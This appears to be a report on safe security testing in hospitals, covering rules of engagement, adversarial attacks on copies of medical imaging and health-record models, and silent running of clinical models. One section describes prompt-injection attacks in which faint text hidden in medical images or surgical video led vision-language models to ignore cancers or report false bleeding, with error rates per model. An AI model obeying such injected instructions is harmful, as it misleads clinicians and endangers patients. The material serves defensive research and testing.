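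If the test cannot otherwise continue, the authority can allow testers and defenders to work together for a limited period, an arrangement known as purple teaming. This gives up secrecy in exchange for closer control. For example, the defenders might detect the testers, confirm that they can block them, and then let them continue. After the attack phase, testers and defenders hold another joint exercise, which can include trying unfinished scenarios on live systems, so the risk to those systems may continue after the covert attack ends.

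At the end of a test, testers must remove their malicious software and any backdoors (hidden ways back into a system). They must also shut down the channels they used to control compromised machines, securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained, and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. The European Commission also lists "scope and date kill switches", which prevent a tester's program, including any copy overlooked in the cleanup, from running outside the agreed systems or after a set date.

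Restoration procedures also have to cover the future use of backups. If a firm backs up a server during the test, the backup may include the testers' software. Someone who restores the server from that backup months later could reinstall the software without knowing it.

### What an owner cannot permit

Permission covers only what the person giving it controls. If part of a network belongs to another company, or several organisations share a system, Scarfone and colleagues advise that the other owners usually have to consent in writing. An attack that crosses a third party's network on the way to its target may also break that company's rules or alarm its security staff. Even traffic on an organisation's own network may contain data that belongs to somebody else.

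Hospitals often rely on outside companies to host their records or maintain their scanners. A hospital can authorise an attack on its own account with a cloud host only as far as the host's terms allow, and it cannot authorise an attack on the host. Testers may have no practical way to ask strangers for consent, so the only safe rule is to stay away from their systems. Similarly, when GitLab tests its own staff, it keeps its deceptive messages off social networks and personal email accounts.

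A written authorisation can look valid even when the person who issued it lacked the authority to do so. In September 2019, two employees of the security company Coalfire entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, at night. The state's judicial branch had hired the company to test its security, and the men had a letter confirming this. They were arrested because the building belonged to the county and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in early 2020.

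Scarfone and colleagues' template includes a signed form for testers to show to police or security guards. As the Iowa case shows, such a form cannot give testers authority that the signer never had. State court officials in that case also said they had not intended a forced entry, although the agreement provided for physical tests. Before a test, the parties therefore need to check who owns each building and system, and describe the riskiest permitted actions in words they all understand the same way.

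Under DORA's procedure, the scope document has to name the supplier of each outsourced system, and the European Commission allows suppliers' staff to join the control team. Firms that share a supplier can also take part in a pooled test, in which at least one scenario includes the supplier's systems. Hospitals that use the same hosted imaging archive could do something similar. One agreed test would expose their patients to less risk than separate tests, and the supplier would have people ready to restore the service.

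### Where medical-device testing takes place

Rules for medical devices apply mainly to manufacturers. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires companies that seek approval for an internet-capable device to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The law does not mention penetration testing, but the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on device cybersecurity, issued in 2023 and revised in 2025, recommends that manufacturers submit penetration test reports. It recommends that the reports cover the testers' independence and expertise, and the scope, duration, methods, and results of the test.

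The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop and check software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Official EU guidance, MDCG 2019-16, includes penetration testing among the methods for checking a device's security, though the regulation itself does not name it.

Because this testing supports an application to sell a device, manufacturers can usually do it on their own units, before any patient depends on them. Those units are the right place to find out whether a burst of network traffic stops an infusion pump, but they have the same limits as any other replica. Neither set of device rules requires a hospital to attack its equipment while patients are using it. A hospital that wants to test a complete live system must write most of its own safeguards, although it can ask manufacturers for their test results and exclude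 devices that failed.

### Accountability in AI red teaming

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should adopt the practices of conventional red teams, including formal rules of engagement. Under their proposal, the organisation that owns the system defines the scope and goals, and gives reasonable legal protection to people who test in good faith. The testers stay within the agreed limits and responsibly disclose what they find, and each side can then hold the other to its promises.

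Sinha and colleagues consider this mutual accountability weak in AI testing. Leading AI companies' usage policies often do not protect good-faith researchers, and researchers often do not follow standard disclosure practices. In one example they give, researchers told OpenAI about a vulnerability that let people extract training data from AI models. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Better coordination might have prevented this, though the example concerns what happened after a weakness was found, not harm caused during a test.

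Sinha and colleagues describe an opposing view that AI systems differ fundamentally from ordinary software. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate reward programmes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a weakness is in the AI model or in the software around it.

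That reply is convincing for a hospital's live system, where the AI tool shares a network with everything else and testers could disrupt either. It is less convincing for a researcher testing a chatbot's answers on an isolated copy, because many clauses about outages would have no purpose. The evidence for a gap in practice is also limited. None of the 99 AI papers in the review that Sinha and colleagues use reported a pre-engagement stage, when teams agree on rules, but some teams may have had a contract and not thought it worth describing in a research paper.

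An organisation that uses AI agents as testers needs technical limits as well as written rules. A signature page makes human testers accountable, but it cannot stop a program from leaving the agreed scope.

### Whether written rules reduce harm

Most of these rules come from the experience of people who run tests. The European Commission cites experience with TIBER-EU in explaining the choice of control team lead, the use of at least two test managers, and the 12-week minimum. That experience is a good reason to take the rules seriously, especially where it is obvious how a rule works. For example, a tester who knows that a machine is on the exclusion list is less likely to attack it. But the regulation contains no accident rates for tests with and without these safeguards, and few researchers have tried to measure the difference.

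Simply comparing accident rates between organisations with and without careful written rules could also mislead. Organisations that write careful rules probably hire more experienced testers and keep better backups, so they might have fewer accidents even if the rules had no effect. They might also report more accidents, because their staff know what to record. Some rules are not safeguards at all, such as those that keep a test secret to make it more realistic, which also makes it riskier.

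DORA could eventually provide better evidence, because many firms will have to repeat similar tests under the same procedure. Their reports must already include departures from the plan, leg-ups, and risk management measures. However, the European Commission's lists of required contents don't specifically mention interruptions or damage caused by the test. If authorities collected that information, along with the number of suspensions and the time needed to restore each system, they could calculate how often supervised live tests go wrong. Hospitals would still need their own figures, because data from bank servers is a poor guide to the reliability of old ventilators.

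## Experiments on copies of medical imaging models

Rules of engagement limit what testers may do to a live system, but testers can answer some questions without one. To find out whether an altered scan would mislead an AI tool, researchers can alter a copy of an old scan and run it through a copy of the tool. They can also show the altered scan to radiologists who are not treating the patient.

### Invisible changes and false findings

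An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. In the standard form, the alteration is tiny. If x is an image that the model f classifies correctly, and d is the change, then x + d is an adversarial example when

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice easily. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) sets it at 1 percent of the brightness range in most of its experiments. Attacks on models that read health records work on the same principle but alter laboratory values instead of pixels.

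The pattern of the changes made to an image matters much more than their size. Bortsova and colleagues showed this with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.86 on unaltered images, 0.44 under attack, and 0.85 when the researchers shuffled the same changes at random among the pixels.

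Tampering that adds or removes a finding can mislead radiologists as well as AI tools. If someone inserts a convincing tumour, a radiologist and a good AI tool will both report it, because they are correctly reading an image that no longer matches the patient. An adversarial example, by contrast, leaves the signs of disease unchanged, so a radiologist who looks at it should still reach the right diagnosis.

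The two attacks therefore need different defences. A more robust model may resist adversarial examples, but it cannot determine whether a realistic tumour was in the original scan. The best protection against false findings is a digital signature that the scanner adds to each scan and the radiologist's software checks. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already allows this, but Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues reported in *CT-GAN* (2019) that they had never seen an imaging archive use it.

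### The CT-GAN reader experiment

Mirsky and colleagues wanted to know whether radiologists would notice false findings in lung scans. They built a program that replaces small blocks of a CT scan with generated tissue, which either contains a cancerous-looking nodule or hides a real one. The program uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The scans came from a free public collection in which radiologists had already marked the nodules.

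Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, took part in two trials. In the first, they diagnosed 80 scans without knowing the experiment's purpose or that anyone had altered the images. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, asking which nodules were real, which were fake, and where someone had removed one. Each scan took about ten minutes to read.

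| | Unaware | After warning |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy scans, unaltered | 10 | 5 |
| Scans with cancer, unaltered | 10 | 5 |
| Scans with cancer inserted | 30 | 5 |
| Scans with cancer removed | 30 | 5 |
| Insertions that succeeded | 99.2% | 70% |
| Removals that succeeded | 95.8% | 90% |

An AI model that had won a million-dollar competition for lung cancer detection in 2017 also analyzed the first 80 scans. It reported cancer in all 30 patients with insertions and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removals.

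The radiologists were competent. On the unaltered scans in the first trial, none of them reported cancer in a healthy patient, and only one missed a patient who had it. Afterwards, one radiologist mentioned noise near one of the removals, and nobody reported anything else unusual.

The exact success rates are less certain. Counted by patient, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of scans with removals, or 90 percent. Counted by nodule, they missed 174 of 183, or 95 percent, so the published 95.8 percent seems closer to the count by nodule. For the second trial, the paper's introduction gives success rates of 60 and 87 percent, not 70 and 90. Three people read only five scans of each kind in that trial, so a single reading changes the result by almost seven percentage points. The tampering usually worked by any of these counts, so the differences don't affect the main finding.

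Warning the radiologists helped, but not enough to make them a reliable safeguard. One learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several fakes, but as a group they identified insertions with 61 percent accuracy and removals with 39 percent, and they had little confidence in their answers. They also called some real cancers fake, a mistake that could delay treatment in a clinic.

Mirsky and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, using a program to paste real tumours from other patients into healthy scans. One radiologist caught all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. Crude tampering is therefore much easier to spot, at least for someone looking for it.

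The researchers argue that more readers would probably not have changed the results, because the three radiologists and the AI model agreed closely. That agreement makes it unlikely that one careless reader produced the result. But it is little evidence of how lung specialists with 20 years of experience would have performed, because none took part.

### What the readers had to agree to

No patient was at risk, because the researchers altered copies of old scans and the radiologists' diagnoses did not go to anyone's doctor. The radiologists did need protection, because they spent hours making diagnoses under a false impression and the results could have embarrassed them.

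The deception had a scientific purpose, since the second trial showed that a warning changes how people read images. Research ethics generally allows deception if an independent committee agrees that the question matters and that a study without deception could not answer it. Participants must still consent to take part, be free to leave, and learn the truth afterwards. A hospital running a similar study should keep individual scores from the readers' managers, or its staff will have good reason to refuse to take part.

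*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) involved less deception than the first CT-GAN trial. Five breast radiologists were asked to label mammograms as real, not real or unsure. They gave verbal consent but did not know how many images were fake. An ethics board at the University of Pittsburgh approved the study. It measured whether the radiologists could spot a fake when asked to look for one, but could not show whether they would have made a wrong diagnosis in ordinary work.

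The study also lists each radiologist's age and years of experience next to her scores, which might be enough for a colleague to recognise her. Giving these as ranges would have served the research almost as well.

### Altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained a model to detect cancer, then used GANs to make healthy images look cancerous and cancerous images look healthy. Among images classified correctly before alteration, the changes altered the model's classification of 42 of 44 cancerous images and 209 of 319 healthy ones, or 69.1 percent overall.

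The model had an AUC of 0.82 and recognised only 44 of the 74 cancer images in the test, so a stronger commercial tool might respond differently. The researchers also shrank the images to make the GANs stable, which may have removed detail that would help a radiologist spot a fake.

In a session where half the images were fake, the radiologists caught between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes, and those with more experience were not consistently better. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and were tested again on new images. Two improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse. One of the two who improved went from catching 51 percent of fakes to 65 percent, but the share of genuine images she recognised fell from 65 to 49 percent, so much of her improvement may have come from being readier to call any image fake.

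### How much the attacker knows

The easiest way to make an adversarial example is to calculate it from the target model. Outsiders rarely have a hospital's model, so they would have to build a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and hope these also work on the hospital's model. Bortsova and colleagues measured how often this succeeds, using public collections of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node tissue images. They trained target models on one half of each collection and substitutes on the same half or the other half.

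| Substitute model | AUC, retina | AUC, chest X-ray | AUC, lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

These substitutes were trained on a lot of data from the same source as the target's. An attacker who knows less generally does less damage. When the researchers halved the amount of training data for the retinal attack and also changed the substitute's design, the target's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.80.

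Developers can remove much of this protection when they start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and then train it on medical images, as they often do. When both the retinal model and a substitute of the same design began this way and used the same medical images, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning that the target ranked almost every diseased image below the healthy ones. When the substitute had a different design, the AUC still fell to 0.24. The effect was smaller for chest X-rays and was reversed for lymph-node images, where starting with ImageNet had not improved the model's accuracy.

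A hospital has to decide what it wants to learn from an offline test. Attacking an exact copy of the model shows roughly how much harm an attacker could do if the model leaked, while attacking a substitute gives a better idea of what an outsider could do. Both results are useful, but a success rate means little unless the report also states how much the attacker knew about the model.

### Newer attacks and attempts to detect them

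*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The model redraws the whole X-ray slightly, so the change looks less like added noise. The attacks reduced the AUCs of three classifiers that check for several diseases at once from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. These attacks used the target models directly, and the researchers did not test whether the images would also mislead a model that the attacker could not access.

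A clinician compared the X-rays before and after the attack. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9 percent of the images in a test with one disease, atelectasis (a partial lung collapse), but for only 73.8 percent in a test with several diseases. The attack may therefore have added visible false findings to about a quarter of the images in the second test, and the model's new answer might be a reasonable reading of some of them. Only one clinician made these judgements, and Pal and colleagues say that several radiologists should repeat the comparison.

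Blurring or compressing the images barely protected against the attacks. Training a model on attacked images raised its AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below the roughly 0.80 it achieved on unaltered images.

Another approach is to detect the attack and send the image to a person. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a method that adds a little random noise to each image and runs the model again. An adversarial change depends on a precise pattern, so noise tends to disrupt it and shift the model's answer back, while the answer for an unaltered image usually changes very little. Across nine models for chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, the method caught an average of 94.8 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0 percent of unaltered images.

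That detection rate covers only attacks that changed the model's answer. When the researchers included failed attacks on one of the chest X-ray models, the rate fell from about 99 to 86 percent. Missing a failed attack does not cause a wrong diagnosis, but the hospital would lose a sign that someone had tampered with its images.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because real attacks are presumably rare. If one scan in 1,000 were an adversarial example, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would produce about 30 false alarms for each real attack, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

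The detector also has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that it is difficult to design an attack that survives random noise, but they did not try to design one. Their argument may not hold, since Bortsova and colleagues cite several earlier defences that failed once attackers took them into account. The detector probably would not catch a tumour like those in the CT-GAN experiment either, because a little noise does not make a realistic tumour disappear.

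### Instructions hidden in images

Vision-language models take images and text together as input and answer in words. This creates another weakness, called prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in that input. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's design, only a way to add text to the image or the user's request.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and tissue slides. The researchers added instructions to ignore the cancer, sometimes in tiny or faint text that a person might not notice. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack, using misleading on-screen text in 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video.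 The table shows how often each model missed a cancer or gave a wrong answer about a clip.

| Model | Material | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Cancer images | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cancer images | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Cancer images | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | Cancer images | 41% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Surgical video | 26% | 78% |
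| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Surgical video | 20% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | Surgical video | 35% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Surgical video | 30% | 84% |

The video figures are for text that stayed on screen throughout the clip. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less. The attack could also cause false alarms. When the text said there was bleeding in clips that showed none, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70 to 3 percent.

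Newer models have replaced all eight, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more resistant than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it sometimes warned that the text on screen did not fit the video. Later models may be better still, but a hospital should test the version it plans to use before assuming so, and test again after each update.

Several of these models made too many errors to be trusted with a diagnosis even without an attack. All 18 still images showed cancer, so that experiment also could not measure how often the models would report cancer in a healthy patient.

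Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instruction reduced the attack's success rate against it from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, which would still be far too high for a hospital.

### Keeping the experiment offline

Patients are safe in these experiments only if the copy is truly separate from the hospital, starting with the data. Researchers have to remove names and numbers from the image files, but this may not be enough. Ultrasound pictures sometimes have the patient's name printed in the image itself, and software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a detailed head scan. Using public image collections avoids much of this work, but the model may have already been trained on those images, which could distort the results.

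The researchers also need their own copy of the model. Zhou and colleagues and Bortsova and colleagues trained their own models, and the CT-GAN team used one that was already public. Commercial vision-language models are harder to isolate because they usually run on the developer's computers, so testers send their images to an outside company and share its service with other users. As with any cloud host, the hospital needs to check the company's terms and its own rules on where patient data may go.

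Altered images must have no route back to the imaging archive. Otherwise, a scan with a false tumour could end up in a real patient's file, which is the kind of harm the offline experiment was meant to avoid. An archive usually accepts images from any machine on its list of known devices, so the research computer should not be on that list. Researchers can make the transfer from the archive one-way, give the copied scans new identification numbers and mark every altered file. If radiologists are not supposed to know which scans are fake, the mark can go in the file's metadata, and someone who is not reading the scans can keep the key. The radiologists should also use a separate workstation, because they could more easily save a file in the wrong place on a familiar screen.

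The last safeguard concerns what researchers publish. Mirsky and colleagues put their code and altered scans online. This let others check the work and develop ways to detect the tampering, but also gave a working tool to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Even without an attacker, altered scans can cause trouble if someone mixes them with the originals and trains a cancer model on them. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, share their images only under signed agreements, mainly to protect patients' privacy.

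Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of hospital tools keep some details of a model's design and training data private but publish how they evaluated it. Researchers who study attacks could take a similar approach by publishing their methods and full results, and giving the attack code and labelled images only to people who have a good reason to use them. Withholding the detailed results would prevent outsiders from finding inconsistencies like those in the CT-GAN figures.

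### From a misread image to a harmed patient

In an offline experiment, researchers give the model or the radiologist an image that has already been altered. A real attacker would first have to gain access to the scan and change it after the scanner made it but before anyone read it. The success rates don't measure how hard that is. The CT-GAN team investigated it separately by entering a hospital's network with permission.

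Other checks might also catch the mistake. As Zhou and colleagues point out, radiologists normally have a patient's notes and earlier images. A patient whose scan had a tumour added would probably have further tests, and a biopsy would find no cancer, but the patient could still go through an unnecessary procedure and weeks of fear. Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous because a scan that looks normal gives nobody a reason to look again. The cancer may keep growing until it causes symptoms or appears on a later, unaltered scan.

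These experiments also don't show what care a patient would receive. The CT-GAN radiologists thought all of the inserted cancers needed follow-up and about a third needed an immediate biopsy or surgery. But they were giving opinions about scans, and no surgeon had to decide whether to operate. The mix of images was also unrealistic, since three-quarters of the scans in the first trial were fake.

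Despite these gaps, offline results can make a live test safer. If a hospital already knows that an altered scan would mislead its AI tool, it has no reason to show one to staff who are treating patients. The live test only has to check whether an intruder could change a file in the archive, and a harmless, clearly marked test image is enough for that.

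## Experiments on copies of clinical prediction models, and silent running in hospitals

Testers can attack an offline copy of a prediction model, as they can with an imaging model, but they have less freedom in what they change. Doctors and nurses read individual laboratory results, unlike the individual pixels of a scan, and would question a value that no living patient could have.

The altered values also have to agree with each other. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, cannot be lower than diastolic pressure. A patient's temperature does not fall from 37°C to 33°C and recover within two hours. Suppose X is a table of a patient's measurements, with one row for each hour, and D is the set of changes. If the model f raises an alert when the risk reaches a threshold t, an attacker who wants to hide a patient in danger needs

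f(X) ≥ t and f(X + D) < t

while every value in X + D stays medically possible, changes no faster than a body can, and fits the other values. In an attack on an image, a single limit ε keeps the change inconspicuous. Here, someone who knows medicine has to set limits for each measurement. Diagnoses are more awkward still, because a diagnosis code is either in the record or not. An attacker has to add, delete or swap whole codes.

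It is also harder to tell whether the model made an error, because a nurse sees the same numbers that the model receives. If a tester lowers a patient's lactate (a blood chemical that rises in severe sepsis) from 4.5 to 1.0, the model should report a lower risk, just as an imaging model should report a convincing false tumour. The experiment reveals a weakness in the model only if a clinician would judge the original and altered records alike.

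### Early attacks on health-record models

Researchers first used these attacks partly to learn what the models depended on. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used them to find the parts of a patient's record where a change most affects a deep-learning model. Another early method, the Longitudinal Adversarial Attack (LAVA), works on a patient's history of visits. According to *SurvAttack* (2024), LAVA combines two measures of how much each item influences the prediction, then picks the best item to alter at a particular visit. LAVA requires access to the model's internals.

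*MedAttacker* (2021) describes a method that doesn't need this access. It learns by trial and error which position in the record to change and what to put there. Against RETAIN, a model that predicts disease from past visits, LAVA succeeded in 10.9 to 12.3 percent of attempts. MedAttacker was 73 percent as effective as LAVA on heart-failure data and 81 percent as effective on kidney-disease data, so it succeeded in roughly 8 to 10 percent of attempts.

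These rates are far below those of the imaging attacks, but the experiments differed in their models, data and permitted changes, so the comparison doesn't prove that health-record models are more robust. With a 10 percent success rate, an attacker who wants to harm a particular patient would probably fail, but one who wants to discredit the model could try thousands of records and keep the ones that work.

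*SurvAttack* extends the approach to survival models, which estimate how long a patient is likely to live. It guides its changes to patient records with a medical ontology, a vocabulary that records how diagnoses and treatments are related. This should produce more believable records than random swaps. However, two closely related codes can describe very different patients, as "sepsis" and "septic shock" do, so a clinician should check a sample of the altered records before anyone counts them as successful attacks.

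### Constructed patients whom the models missed

Adversarial attacks change a model's score when it should stay the same, but a model can also fail without an attacker, by not changing its score when it should. Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested for this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), using made-up patients who were obviously in danger.

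They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, mainly using a public collection of 21,139 stays. They built most of the test cases by taking the records of five patients who had survived with healthy vital signs and changing one or more of those signs to dangerously high or low values. They kept each value within the range seen in real patients and made the changes from hour to hour plausible. For 12 more cases, they started from other healthy records and used a program to gradually worsen the patient's recorded condition. In all, they built 177,507 cases for which the models should have predicted a high risk of death.

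The models failed to recognise 66 percent of these dangers, according to the paper's summary, but the results differed greatly between the three models that the researchers tested most fully. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that reads measurements in sequence. The third model, a channel-wise LSTM, processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

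| Cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The channel-wise model was the worst of the three at recognising a single abnormal sign and the best at recognising several, so a hospital that ran only one of these tests could pick the wrong model. The LSTM's lead on gradual deterioration may be partly due to how the test cases were made, because Pias and colleagues generated them by following the changes that most affected the LSTM's own predictions.

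Some of the errors arose because logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the input increases. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, but the model detected danger at no more than one end of each vital sign's range.

The neural networks could learn a U-shape but often did not. The channel-wise model estimated a 1 percent risk of death for a patient with no movement response after a brain injury, and a 58 percent risk for an otherwise identical patient who could still move a little. Pias and colleagues found that the training data contained few extreme values. Giving extra weight to the patients who died, or generating more examples like them, helped little. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, responded better to several vital signs but still missed dangerously slow breathing and high fever.

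The 66 percent figure has several limitations. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. The researchers labelled the rest using published ranges for vital signs, and expected the models to predict death if a patient's values stayed in a dangerous zone. Many real patients with 48 hours of high blood pressure survive, so some of the models' "misses" may have been reasonable predictions. The constructed patients with several abnormal signs were also much less like the training data than ordinary test patients, and some of the combinations may never occur. These were research models, and a commercial product might do better or worse.

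The study is still good evidence that a model with a respectable average score can have serious blind spots. To address them, the paper suggests applying simple medical rules before the model, so that a patient who is barely breathing triggers an alarm whatever the model predicts. A hospital that already has such rules should keep them when it introduces a prediction model.

### What past records revealed about a sepsis model

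Testers can also find serious faults using records of real patients rather than invented ones. Epic, whose record software many US hospitals use, supplies a model that predicts sepsis. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, meaning a check by people who had not developed it, on patients it had not learned from. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it flagged 18 percent of all stays but identified only a third of the patients who developed sepsis.

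External validations of that version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Some of this variation comes from which scores researchers count. A model that recalculates every hour produces 120 scores during a five-day stay. Many studies keep only the patient's highest score, which shows whether the model ever flagged the patient but not how many alerts nurses would have had to answer.

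Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that version 1 used the same fixed weights everywhere, whereas each hospital trains version 2 on its own patients, using a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) studied 227,091 stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The 2021 result therefore no longer describes the current product.

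Version 2 still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. A model can have both problems despite a high AUC. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80 percent of those 50 and 10 percent of the other patients. It would flag 40 patients with sepsis and 95 without, so most of the alerts would be false. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

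Past records may be tidier than the data a live model receives. For example, a laboratory result stored under the time of the blood sample may have reached the record two hours later. A validation that ignores this delay gives the model information it would not have had in live use. Version 2's inputs also include drugs and procedures, so its predictions may sometimes reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. A hospital can learn more about both problems by recording the model's predictions in real time.

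### How silent running works

In silent running, the model receives a copy of each patient's data at the moment it would receive it in ordinary use, with any gaps and delays. Its scores, along with the time and model version, go to a separate store that the treating staff cannot see. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) specifies that the output should not enter the medical record.

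The researchers then wait for the outcome and compare it with the prediction. They need to define the outcome beforehand. Otherwise, they could choose whichever definition makes the model look best. If the final outcome takes years, *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an earlier, closely related one.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would justify going live. Reasonable criteria include the share of sick patients the model must find, the most false alerts a ward can handle, and how often a score may arrive late or not at all. *P-WIN deployment* (2026), a paper on a model for children's intensive care, argues for counting alerts per patient per day, because staff deal with individual alerts.

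Silent running is widely recommended, but few results have been published. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, note that researchers also call it a silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation. They say that the lack of evidence on how products perform locally is a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed research on what happens to medical AI after its development. Only 18 studies, including silent trials, met their criteria, and direct evidence from live use came mostly from radiology and high-income countries.

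### A file format that broke a model

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys would need surgery. Some infants with the condition have painful tests that expose them to radiation, and the hospital hoped to spare those who would recover anyway. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images.

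From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on images from the same visits. The AUC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model predicted a need for surgery on all 523 kidney scans, including the 387 scans of kidneys that did not need it.

The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which the model could not process correctly even after the usual preparation. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

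They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.91 and identified 97 percent of the kidneys that needed surgery, above the clinicians' 90 percent target. It also flagged 46 percent of the kidneys that did not need it. The planned next step was a clinical trial rather than routine use.

Testing on more images from the original collection would probably have missed the fault, because those images had the same format as the training images. Ötles's infection model also lost accuracy for a similar reason, but much less. However, who had surgery is an imperfect measure of who needed it, since it depends partly on what surgeons and parents decide. The researchers also supplied the images to the program themselves, so the trial did not test an automatic feed like the one a sepsis score needs.

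Hospitals can also use the results of silent running to prepare a safety case, the document that sets out a computer system's risks and how the hospital controls them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes an AI tool for chest X-rays that ran silently in Britain's National Health Service. Staff reviewed the results afterwards and used them to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety case.

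### Attacking a silent model with synthetic patients

A silent trial tests a model only on the real patients who happen to arrive, and a dangerous combination of inputs may not appear for months. The orthopaedic guide therefore requires researchers to document stress tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before a model influences care. Testers can use synthetic patients to stress-test a risk score.

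Suppose a hospital is silently running a sepsis model. Testers create a synthetic patient whose blood pressure falls and breathing quickens over six hours, much like the cases that Pias and colleagues built. They check whether and how soon the hidden score rises, and repeat the test with a laboratory result missing, delayed or falsely normal. Unlike an offline attack, this shows whether the hospital's own software rejects an impossible value and whether whoever monitors the model notices anything odd.

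Silent running hides the model's output, but staff and other software may still see a synthetic patient used to test it. The hospital's record system passes information to many other programs, and any of them may treat the synthetic patient as real. If someone has connected the model's score to the rapid-response team's pagers in preparation for the launch, an alert might send doctors to a patient who does not exist, perhaps taking them away from a real one. If the testers assigned the synthetic patient to a real bed, staff might treat the person in that bed for the wrong illness. An invented laboratory order could also send someone to take blood.

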